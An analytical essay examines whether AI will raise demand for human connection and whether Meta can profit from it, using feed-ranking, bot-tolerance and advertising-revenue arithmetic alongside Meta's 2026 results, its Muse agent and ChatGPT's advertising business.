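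AI can imitate an influencer more easily than a friend, who shares memories with you and can meet you for lunch. A creator with a million followers can reply to very few of them, so a follower may never notice that the creator is an AI. An AI account could reply to every comment and seem warmer than a human celebrity. The human presence on Meta's apps has therefore become easier to fake as the apps have shifted from friends' posts to strangers' videos.

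### Meta's plans for people and for AI

Mosseri said "We're betting on people" in a July 2026 video reported by The News International. The following week, Zuckerberg promised investors a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" made by AI.

Mosseri had been warning about AI content since the start of the year. LexisNexis reports that he wrote in an essay that the old Instagram feed of polished photographs "is dead" and that people now share unpolished moments in private messages. He expected creators to post deliberately unflattering pictures to prove that they were real. According to Famous Campaigns' *10 hard truths about Instagram in 2026*, he also wrote that Instagram needed to label AI content, verify authentic content and tell users more about who is behind an account.

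In October, an artist complained that Instagram users were posting AI copies of his work. *Instagram chief says stronger AI slop prevention is needed* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports Mosseri's reply that banning AI content wasn't practical, but that Instagram wanted to stop people from using AI to rip off creators. He acknowledged that there is "a lot of slop out there", meaning low-quality AI content. He also said that Instagram tries to show people what they will like, whatever its origin, and doesn't reduce the reach of content just because AI made it.

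Some of these aims are compatible. A grandmother who uses Meta's model to animate a drawing for her grandchildren is using AI to reach people, and labeling the animation as AI-generated doesn't change that. Mosseri also presents AI as something that "expands what people can do".

The conflict comes from the way Instagram fills its feed. Suppose that on a given day it can choose from 20 posts by a user's friends and 180 by creators, and that each post is equally likely to rank near the top. Friends will get about 10 per cent of the top places. If Meta then adds 1,800 AI videos that are no better on average, friends will get only about 1 per cent, because their 20 posts now compete with 1,980 others. AI videos that are only as appealing as friends' posts can therefore crowd them out if there are far more of them.

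Meta could prevent this by reserving places for friends, and poor AI videos would rank lower than in this example. Users could also ask for fewer AI videos, since Meta told investors that people can now write instructions to Instagram's algorithm in ordinary language. But that works only if Instagram can recognise AI videos. Labels help viewers judge what they see, but they don't give human work a better chance of reaching viewers, because they appear after the algorithm has picked the video.

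If AI videos held users' attention better than human ones, we would learn whether Meta is betting on people. Under the rule Mosseri described, Instagram would show more of the AI videos.

Feeds made entirely of AI video have offered an early test of demand. OpenAI's Sora app fell to 59th place in the App Store, as Thompson noted in January, but this is only weak evidence that demand is low. Meta's AI video feed, Vibes, wasn't among the several new products Zuckerberg named in his opening remarks in July. That is also weak evidence, since a chief executive can have many reasons for leaving a product out of a speech.

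Zuckerberg's plan could still succeed even if these feeds fail completely. People have to choose to open a separate app and come back to it, but they can come across AI videos on Instagram while they are already scrolling. Someone who would never choose a feed with no humans in it might still watch AI clips that appear between human ones.

### Where people talk to each other

Boasberg called Meta's apps "primarily recommendation systems hooked onto messaging tools". Most of the contact happens through the messaging tools. In 2018, people already sent 63 Facebook messages for every post, and they usually shared pictures with friends privately.

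The feed also prompts messages, because people send recommended videos to their friends. A man who sends his sister a clip of a dog like the one they grew up with may start a conversation they would not otherwise have had. This is probably the best case for Meta as a supplier of human connection, because strangers' videos then complement contact instead of replacing it.

Some evidence suggests that this sharing is growing. Meta told investors that its largest single improvement to the ranking of Reels had raised visits to Instagram by 0.15 per cent, with an especially strong effect on how often people reshared videos. But a forwarded video becomes mutual contact only when somebody replies, and Meta didn't say how often that happens. A count of replies would show whether friends talk about the Reels they share or just forward them.

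TikTok has had less success as a place for friends. Its American users spend more than 70 per cent of their time on its main recommended feed and about 1 per cent in a tab for friends' videos. Fewer than one in ten import their contacts. Yet in one survey, 51 per cent said they used TikTok to watch their friends' videos, which is another reason to be wary of what people say about their own use.

WhatsApp is Meta's strongest case that it still connects people. It set a record of 30 million messages a second during the 2026 World Cup final, and most of those were probably between friends and relatives. Message totals are a less reliable measure of human contact in an ordinary week, because more than a million businesses use Meta's AI agents to answer customers on WhatsApp and Messenger. Zuckerberg expects messaging apps to matter more as people talk to more AI agents, so a rising number of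 messages could reflect more conversations with software.

Meta is also building products for smaller groups. In 2026 it launched Instants, an Instagram feature for sharing with friends, and Forum, a separate app for groups. Zuckerberg mentioned both to investors without saying how many people use them. They compete with Discord and the other small communities where Kahlert expects people to go, and with any app that has group chat. But an established group is hard to move because everyone has to switch together. If AI makes people want more contact with people they already know, many will use WhatsApp simply because their families are there.

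A messaging app is much less useful to someone who has nobody to message. The students in the UBC trial were given a partner, but someone with nobody to message needs an open place to meet new people, such as a public group, a comment section or a forum, where it is also hardest to know who is human.

### When people can't tell who is human

For someone looking for company, answering a stranger is worth the effort only if the stranger is likely enough to be human. Suppose a good exchange with a person is worth 10 points to her, an exchange with a bot is worth nothing, and writing a thoughtful reply takes effort equivalent to 4 points. Replying is then worthwhile if more than 40 per cent of the accounts she meets are human. Below that, she will do better in a group chat with people she knows, even if she would have preferred to make a new friend.

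When a person leaves a social network, it gets worse for everyone who stays. Suppose a forum has 100 people who differ in how many bots they will tolerate. One will stay if 1 per cent of accounts are human, the next needs 2 per cent, and so on up to a person who needs 100. Then 50 bots join. People now make up 67 per cent of accounts, so the 33 who need more than that leave. Their departure lowers the human share to 57 per cent, and ten more leave. The forum settles at 50 people and 50 bots, so bots that were a third of accounts when they arrived have driven out half the people.

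Under these assumptions, each bot eventually drives out one person, and 100 bots would empty the forum. The real effect could be much smaller, because people may not notice the bots, and their operators may remove them when there are fewer people to fool. People who come only to watch may not mind the bots, so a network could keep its viewers even if people stop talking to each other there.

There is still little evidence that this is happening. Social Media Today's *Instagram chief outlines the challenges of AI content* argues that users have become less likely to share posts because they don't know whether the posts are real, but this is commentary, not measurement. The trial evidence shows that people began moving from public posts to private messages long before AI could produce convincing videos. AI may still speed up that move.

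If open networks do empty out, the change will mostly hurt people who have few friends and need to meet someone new, since people with plenty of friends can talk in closed groups. If Thompson is right that AI isolates people, these are the users his argument depends on, and AI would be spoiling the places where they could find company.

### What proof of personhood offers and costs

A proof-of-personhood scheme gives each person one credential, which they can use to show a website that they are real and haven't already registered under another name, ideally without revealing who they are. In the forum above, this would keep out the 50 bots unless their owner could find 50 people willing to lend their credentials.

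A social network can establish that someone is a distinct person in several ways. Government documents work well for people who have them, but many don't, and others have good reasons not to show theirs to a social network. World, a project that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb and checks that the same eyes haven't registered before. People don't need a passport for this, but they have to travel to an Orb and trust the project with a scan of their eyes, which they can't change if something goes wrong. A third method lets existing members vouch for new ones. It is private and costs little to run, but it favours people who already know somebody, so it helps isolated people least.

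Checking that users are real people could also shut out many of them by mistake. If Instagram required a check that wrongly rejected one real person in a thousand, about two million of its two billion daily users would lose access.

Even a perfect check would not stop people from selling or renting out their credentials, so the scheme makes bots more expensive but not impossible. If renting a credential costs $30 and a spam account earns $10 before Instagram removes it, the spammer will give up, but the maker of a popular AI influencer, who might earn thousands, will still pay.

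The other gap is that a credential proves that a person is responsible for an account, but not that a person wrote the post or appears in the video. The two makers with 2.2 million followers are presumably human and could pass any check, as could a man who lets an AI agent write to his friends for him. Mosseri has suggested cryptographically signing photographs to show that they are real, according to TechCentral.ie's *Instagram chief predicts “more raw aesthetics” as AI takes over* (2026). A signature could confirm that a particular camera took a picture, but not that the camera was pointed at a real scene instead of a screen.

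People who already know each other don't need proof that the other is human. Facebook's friend lists once gave Meta something close to proof of personhood without a separate check, because users had met most of the people on them. Those lists would be valuable again in a network full of convincing fakes, if Meta could get people to update them.

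## Whether more demand for connection would pay for companies that sell attention

Thompson's fourth premise is that social networks can turn a stronger desire for human connection into revenue. Knowing that an account belongs to a friend helps people, but Meta earns more only if they see more adverts or advertisers pay more for each one. Revenue therefore depends on how people act on the desire. A conversation leaves much less room for adverts than an hour of videos.

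### How hours become revenue

Meta's advertising revenue is its users' total hours × adverts per hour × average price per advert. The company doesn't publish its hours or adverts per hour, but it does report growth in impressions (hours × adverts per hour) and in the average price per advert. In the second quarter of 2026, impressions rose by 14 per cent and the price by 12 per cent. Together, these imply a rise in advertising revenue of about 28 per cent (1.14 × 1.12 ≈ 1.28), close to the 27 per cent Meta reported.

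The two figures differ only because of rounding. The average price is revenue divided by impressions, so the formula is true by definition. It shows where growth comes from, but not whether Meta's strategy is working. The table adds first-quarter figures from Meta (2026) and third-quarter figures from EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings* (2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Impressions | Price per advert | The two multiplied | Reported growth |
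|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +19% | +12% | +33% | 33% (all revenue) |
| Second | +14% | +12% | +28% | 27% (adverts) |
| Third | +10% | +14% | +25% | 26% (adverts) |

If people were turning to Meta's apps for company, they would spend more hours there, and ad impressions would rise. Impressions did rise, but more slowly each quarter. Showing more adverts accounted for about three-fifths of the growth in advertising revenue in the first quarter and about two-fifths in the third. Higher prices accounted for the rest. Meta had 3 per cent more daily users in the third quarter than a year earlier, so impressions per user rose by only about 7 per cent, down from about 14 per cent in the first quarter.

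Thompson could still be right despite the slowdown. Impressions grew faster in the second half of 2025 than in the first, so the later quarters of 2026 are compared with stronger quarters a year earlier. Meta may also have chosen to add adverts more slowly. On the July call, its finance chief, Susan Li, attributed the second-quarter increase to more users, more engagement and changes in ad load, but didn't say how much each contributed.

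### Why the kind of hour matters

Suppose a group of people spends 100 hours on Meta's apps, 20 of them messaging and 80 scrolling through feeds. If they see 2 adverts an hour while messaging and 30 an hour in the feeds, they will see 40 adverts while messaging and 2,400 in the feeds, or 2,440 in total.

Now AI makes them want more contact with friends, so they spend 50 per cent more time messaging, but chatbots replace a tenth of their time in the feeds. They see 60 adverts while messaging and 2,160 in the feeds. The total of 2,220 is 9 per cent lower than before, although they spend two more hours on Meta's apps.

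| | Messaging hours | Feed hours | Adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 80 | 2,440 |
| More messaging, less scrolling | 30 | 72 | 2,220 |
| Same messaging, more scrolling | 20 | 88 | 2,680 |

In the last row, people respond to loneliness by watching 10 per cent more videos, and the number of adverts rises by the same percentage. With these numbers, Meta does better if lonely people scroll than if they talk to their friends.

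An hour of scrolling shows people as many adverts as 15 hours of messaging, so messaging time would have to grow sevenfold to make up for the loss of 8 hours of scrolling. Meta could also put more adverts in its messaging apps. To get back to 2,440 adverts, it would have to show more than 9 an hour instead of 2, and people might move their chats to an app with fewer interruptions.

Messaging could help Meta more than this suggests if it draws people into the feeds. Someone who opens Instagram to answer her sister may stay to watch a few videos. In the example, each extra hour of messaging would need to lead to about 44 more minutes of scrolling to replace the missing adverts. That could happen on Instagram, where messages and videos are in the same app, but it is less likely on WhatsApp, where most people go to chat.

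Higher advert prices could mask the loss. If each advert sold for 10 per cent more, revenue would stay the same while the group saw fewer adverts. Meta's prices rose by 14 per cent in the third quarter, so we can't conclude from healthy revenue alone that people are spending more time where Meta makes its money.

### What messaging earns

In the second quarter of 2026, Meta made $59.4 billion from adverts and about $1 billion from everything else in its apps. This other revenue grew by 73 per cent in a year, mainly because of subscriptions and paid messaging, which businesses use to reach customers on WhatsApp.

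The gap remained wide in the third quarter. The apps' revenue was $64.16 billion, including $63.06 billion from adverts, according to 정 (2026), in *메타 3분기 매출 26% 늘었지만⋯소송 비용에 순익 부진*. That leaves about $1.1 billion in other revenue. A year earlier, other revenue was $690 million, according to PPC Land's *meta reports 26 revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* (2025). It therefore rose by about 59 per cent, or $0.4 billion, while advertising revenue rose by about $13 billion.

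These figures understate what messaging is worth to Meta, because Meta counts revenue from adverts that open a chat as advertising revenue. A person might see a furniture shop's advert on Instagram, tap it and ask a question on WhatsApp. Revenue from adverts that open WhatsApp chats rose by 60 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2025, according to The Acquirer's Multiple's *Meta Platforms Q3 2025* (2025). But Meta can usually sell such an advert only because the person was scrolling. The chat raises the advert's price by making it more useful to the shop.

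Paid messaging also involves little human connection. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), Li said that marketing messages contributed most to the growth in paid messaging, and that practical messages, such as those that help people log in, were also rising rapidly. Movida, a Brazilian car rental company, uses Meta's AI agent to take bookings on WhatsApp, and the agent handles 85 per cent of those conversations without human help. Paid messaging could grow for years even if people write to their friends no more than they do now.

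Meta is looking for ways to earn more from personal messaging without putting adverts in chats. It shows adverts in Status, where WhatsApp users post short-lived updates for their contacts. In July it was still expanding these adverts around the world. If AI makes people want more news from people they know, Status may be where Meta benefits most directly. Meta hasn't said how much Status earns.

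### The long-run case for the networks

Social networks could become more profitable over many years even if they provide little two-way contact between people. Better AI helps them choose posts that keep people watching longer and match adverts to people who will buy something. Meta told investors that new models had raised clicks on Facebook adverts by 8.3 per cent and conversions, such as purchases, by 15.7 per cent.

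Advertisers will pay more for an advert that sells more. If a shop makes $20 on each sale and one in 1,000 people who see its advert buys something, the shop can pay up to 2 cents each time the advert appears. If 15.7 per cent more viewers buy, it can pay up to 2.3 cents. Because advertisers bid against each other, Meta gets some of that gain.

Meta can also find more places to put adverts. In 2026 it finished introducing them worldwide on Threads, its app for short public posts. New space often sells cheaply at first. If Meta sells 100 adverts at $1 each and adds 50 at 40 cents, the average price falls from $1 to 80 cents, but revenue rises from $100 to $120. Thompson says this happened with Stories and Reels.

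He calls Meta's revenue "unbounded by price elasticity" because its apps are free, but adverts still take up users' time. If Meta doubled the adverts in an hour of videos, some people would watch less, just as they would cancel a subscription that became too expensive. Better targeting may increase how many adverts people will accept, since they mind an advert less when it interests them, but there would still be a limit.

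Network effects could protect these profits from competitors. A service has a network effect if it becomes more useful to each person as more people join. A group of ten friends contains 45 pairs who might want to talk, and a rival app that only one of the friends has joined connects none of them. The friends might all prefer the rival but stay where they are because nobody wants to move first.

In feeds of strangers' videos, the network effect works through creators. They attract viewers, who in turn attract more creators and advertisers. Each viewer's choices also help Meta predict what other people will enjoy. These advantages are valuable, but a competitor can overcome them, as TikTok did, more easily than it can get people to leave the app where they have years of family chats. Meta's network effect is therefore probably strongest in messaging, where the company earns little per hour,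 and weaker in the feeds, where it earns most of its money.

Thompson's last reason for optimism is people's interest in each other. If that interest keeps people on Instagram when a rival offers equally entertaining AI videos, it protects all of Meta's other advantages. But someone who watches cooks and comedians on Instagram sees just as many adverts whether she wants company or just entertainment.

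### Adverts in chatbots

OpenAI now sells attention too. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (31 August 2026), it announced that ChatGPT's adverts had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue less than 200 days after launch. Tens of thousands of advertisers were using them. Annualised revenue is what a company would make in a year if its sales continued at their recent pace.

ChatGPT's annualized ad revenue reached $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Advertisers spend more than usual around Cyber Monday, so the $3 billion figure may overstate what OpenAI will earn in an ordinary month. The $2 billion figure is a safer guide, and it still means sales doubled in about three months.

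Meta's third-quarter advertising revenue comes to about $252 billion on the same basis, 84 times OpenAI's higher figure. If ChatGPT's advertising revenue doubled every year from $3 billion, it would take more than six years, until the early 2030s, to match Meta's present revenue, and few businesses keep doubling for that long.

OpenAI also earns much less from adverts per user than Meta does. At $3 billion a year, it earns about $2.50 for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users, while Meta earns about $69 for each of its 3.64 billion daily users. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because daily users are more valuable than weekly ones.

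Advertisers also disagree about how well the adverts work. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that several advertising agencies had complained of poor results days before OpenAI's announcement. Rapid growth can come from advertisers who try something new and don't come back, so we need to know how many renew.

Chatbot adverts may take money from search engines before they take it from Meta. OpenAI emphasises that people come to ChatGPT with clear goals, such as planning a renovation. A builder who wants to reach them might otherwise buy an advert on Google. Thompson says Meta's adverts are different because they show people products they never knew existed. For example, someone watching videos may see a lamp and buy it, even though she wasn't looking for one.

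That distinction may weaken as people tell chatbots more about themselves. If a man talks to ChatGPT every evening about his new allotment, it has many chances to suggest a tool he has never heard of. ChatGPT could then compete for the kind of advertising Meta sells, whether or not it satisfied his desire for company.

### When an agent does the shopping

A personal agent is an AI that carries out tasks for its user, such as finding and paying for a flight. Meta launched one called Muse in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas without being asked.

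More than 10 million people set up a Muse agent within six weeks, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A quarter of them use it every day, mostly for shopping, and the average purchase is over $200. Meta had to ask Stripe, which processes the payments, to raise its credit limits.

Agents could reduce two terms in the revenue formula. If Muse finds a pair of running shoes in a minute, its user doesn't spend an hour browsing and seeing adverts. Advertisers may also pay less for adverts if software chooses the product, because it can compare every shoe on price and quality, regardless of how stylish the adverts are.

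Meta plans to replace some of that revenue by charging businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale. According to Osmonbekov, Zuckerberg said that Meta's apps earn "several hundreds of dollars annually" for each American user and that he expects Muse to earn more. If the apps earn $300 per user and the fee is 5 per cent, Muse would match them when a user spends $6,000 a year through it, the equivalent of 30 purchases of $200. With a 2 per cent fee, it would take 75 such purchases. Heavy shoppers might buy that much, but early users who chose to try a shopping agent are a poor guide to how much everyone else would buy.

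Muse also costs a lot to run. An extra Instagram user costs Meta very little, but an agent that works for someone all day uses computing power the whole time. Zuckerberg wants to make Muse ten times more efficient within a year and hopes it will be highly profitable within several years, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026).

Competitors' agents are a bigger danger to Meta, because it would lose the browsing time without getting the fee. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard called the Personal Agent Protocol, which would let customers' agents deal directly with businesses' agents. If businesses adopt it, agents won't need to visit shopping sites designed for people. Li expects adoption to be uneven, since some businesses don't want to lose their direct relationship with customers.

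An agent might browse a social network for its user. Each morning, a user could ask it whether any friends have had good news, then message them congratulations. They would stay connected to their friends without seeing any adverts in the feed. Meta could try to block other companies' agents from doing this, but reducing demand for the service would be harder.

People's interest in each other gives companies that sell attention some protection. Entertainment is safer than errands, because few people would ask an agent to watch a comedian for them. An Instagram advert may also create the want that an agent acts on, in which case Meta could sell the advert and collect the fee.

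Meta, however, has moved away from Thompson's advice to leave productivity to OpenAI and Anthropic. Zuckerberg spoke about Muse in October, and Bell's (2026) headline was *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. If Muse succeeds, Meta could earn more per American user without bringing people together.

### Cheap AI content and expensive lawsuits

AI-made videos could weaken the network effect that depends on creators. A new video app used to have to recruit thousands of creators before it had an audience to offer them. A company with a good video model can now fill a feed on its first day. If viewers are happy with those videos, Meta's large supply of creators is worth less.

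Meta would still have its data, its advertisers and billions of existing users. It might benefit if AI video helps those users make better posts. In the follow-up call, Li compared Meta's image model to Stories and Reels, which also gave people new ways to create things. But a rival could buy or build a similar model, so the model would give Meta only a temporary advantage.

Meta is safer from such a rival if viewers want a human on the screen, but the mixed results on the human premium don't show whether it applies to short videos.

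Regulators and courts could reduce Meta's profits even if users stay. In August 2026, Meta agreed to settle claims by state attorneys general about social media and teenagers' mental health. It will pay about $18 billion over ten years, depending partly on whether TikTok and YouTube cooperate (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Meta plans to appeal.

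Meta can afford the settlement. Spread evenly, the $18 billion comes to $1.8 billion a year, and Meta's operating profit was $18.8 billion in the second quarter alone. The New Mexico penalty is larger but still less than two quarters' profit at that rate. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) reports that Li warned of further trials about young people.

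A rule that changes the product can reduce revenue every year, whereas a fine is paid once. Limits on how long teenagers can scroll would cut hours, limits on advertising to them would cut ad load, and limits on the use of personal data would make targeting worse and lower ad prices. Such rules would mostly affect the recommended feeds that earn Meta's money. A law against endless scrolling, for example, would hardly affect two friends arranging dinner.

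### What the AI bet costs

Meta's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, fell from 40 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to 20 per cent in the same quarter of 2026. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports that Meta's costs included a $9.89 billion charge for the August settlement. Without that charge, Meta would have had an operating profit of about $22.88 billion on revenue of $64.60 billion, a margin of 35 per cent. The settlement explains about 15 points of the 20-point fall.

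| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating margin | 40% | 20% |
| Operating margin without the August charge | 40% | 35% |
| Capital expenditure | $19.4 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Free cash flow | $10.6 billion | −$2.1 billion |

The other 5 points came from costs that grew faster than revenue. Excluding the settlement charge, Meta's costs rose about 36 per cent and its revenue rose 26 per cent. AI probably accounted for a large part of the rise in costs. For the second quarter, Li listed AI experts' pay, data centres, rented computing power and payments for other companies' AI models among the main causes of rising costs.

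The pattern was similar in the second quarter, but on a smaller scale. Meta's margin fell from 43 to 31 per cent, and its costs included $2.4 billion for legal cases and $1.2 billion for redundancies. Without those costs, the margin would have been about 37 per cent.

Most of the AI spending does not immediately show up in the operating margin, because companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it. If Meta buys $30 billion of servers and expects them to last five years, it subtracts $6 billion from its profits each year. Free cash flow, the money left after a company has paid its running costs and bought equipment and buildings, falls by the full $30 billion when Meta pays for the servers.

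Meta's free cash flow was $784 million in the second quarter and negative in the third. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026 it fell by about $12.8 billion, while capital expenditure rose by about $15.5 billion. The rise in capital expenditure was enough to explain the whole fall, and Meta's operations brought in slightly more cash than before. The fall in cash came mainly from spending on AI. The settlement, which Meta will pay over ten years, mainly reduced the margin.

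Meta expects capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. If it spends $140 billion on equipment that lasts six years, and investors want a return of 8 per cent a year, Meta would need roughly $30 billion of extra cash a year for six years, after paying to run the equipment. That is about 12 per cent of its current annual advertising revenue. Buildings last longer than six years, which lowers the figure, but Meta plans to keep spending heavily in 2027.

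A modest increase in people's desire for company couldn't easily pay for all that, especially if they acted on it by messaging. The spending makes more sense as a bet on better adverts, agents and sales of computing power. Zuckerberg told investors that other companies had offered to rent Meta's computing capacity for much more than it cost. That gives Meta some protection if its own products disappoint, but not if demand for AI computing falls everywhere.

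The size of the bet also seems at odds with Thompson's argument. If AI makes human connection more valuable and people already connect through Meta, then Meta should need less protection from AI than other digital companies do. Thompson would answer that Meta needs the computing power to entertain its users and show them better adverts, and that a rival with better AI could take them away. But if a rival could do that, users' attachment to one another isn't enough to keep them on Meta's platforms.

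### Why strong results can't settle a claim about the 2030s

Investors liked Meta's third-quarter results, and its shares rose more than 5 per cent in after-hours trading, according to Gerut. Revenue had beaten analysts' forecasts, and Muse had made a fast start. The results are good evidence that AI hadn't yet damaged Meta's advertising business.

These results are much weaker evidence about the next decade, because Meta would probably be doing well in 2026 whichever side is right. Someone might think that Thompson and his opponents are equally likely to be right, and that growth of 26 per cent this year had a 90 per cent chance if networks will prosper in the 2030s and an 80 per cent chance if they will decline. The results should raise her confidence in Thompson from 50 to only 53 per cent.

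The 80 per cent is high because the main threats take time. People have to get used to agents, businesses have to adopt ways of dealing with them, and OpenAI has to build a sales force and learn which adverts work. Meta's advertising tools are already improving, and a company can benefit from AI for years before AI gives its customers a better alternative.

In the follow-up call, Li said she was fairly confident that Meta would have good uses for the computing power it was building in 2026 and 2027, but less sure about its needs from 2028. Meta was therefore securing land and power for later years while putting off decisions about expensive chips. Li was talking about computing power, not human connection, but most of the value of a company's shares can depend on years that its own finance chief finds hard to predict.

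Negative free cash flow in 2026 doesn't show that the spending was a mistake, because the spending comes before any revenue it might produce. To learn about the long run, investors would need figures that could distinguish the two views sooner than total revenue can, such as how much time the heaviest AI users spend on feeds, or the share of Muse users who spend less time on Instagram.

### Who else could sell human connection

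Even if people want company more, other businesses may be better placed than social networks to profit. Meta's apps are free, so Meta earns more only if people spend more time on them or advertisers pay more. A concert promoter can raise ticket prices. If 100 people who would once have paid £40 for an evening out together will now pay £50, the promoter can earn £1,000 more from the same two-hour concert.

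AI could make people value contact more without increasing the hours they spend on it. In that case, businesses that charge for access, such as subscription dating apps or membership clubs, could gain, while those that sell their users' time to advertisers, including Reddit and Meta, might gain nothing.

Three sets of figures for 2026 offer a rough test. The first is Meta's other revenue, which grew by 73 per cent in the second quarter and about 59 per cent in the third. Businesses pay for most of the messages, and more businesses have joined. Meta has also become better at choosing who receives their promotions, and subscriptions have grown. All of this could have happened even if people wanted no more contact with each other than before, so the growth doesn't prove that messaging services are gaining from a desire for contact.

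Threads, where people discuss things in public, passed 500 million monthly users in 2026. This seems to be better evidence for Thompson's view, because users can reply to each other. But Zuckerberg told investors that Meta had used its recommendation systems to help Threads grow, so people may have joined because Meta kept showing it to them. A monthly user may also read a few strangers' posts and never reply. Supporting Thompson's view would require data from Meta showing that conversations per person are rising, especially among people who use AI a lot.

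If AI made people want partners more, and they looked for them online, we would expect time on dating apps to rise, but Sensor Tower's estimates for Americans imply that it fell by about 15 per cent in a year. A greater wish to meet people could have caused some of that fall, if some users went to parties instead or found a partner faster. A dating company also loses two customers when it matches a couple who stay together, so time spent is an especially poor measure of how much connection it supplies.

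Reddit and Discord would be useful comparisons because both are organised around groups with shared interests. People use Reddit to ask strangers practical and personal questions, and Discord to talk in groups whose members often know each other. However, Reddit also sells AI companies access to its users' posts, so its revenue can rise because those companies need human writing, even if people don't want more human company. Many Discord groups form around games, so a popular new game could attract more people than loneliness does.

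Live events come closest to selling what a chatbot can't offer, since people pay to be in the same place. But ticket sales also rise when incomes grow or famous performers tour, and the World Cup would complicate any comparison of 2026 sales with those of 2025. A fairer test would follow regular local events, such as quiz nights and amateur choirs, and compare places where AI use grew quickly with similar places where it grew slowly. If Thompson is right about what people want, attendance or prices should have risen more where AI use grew quickly, whether or not Meta earned anything from it.
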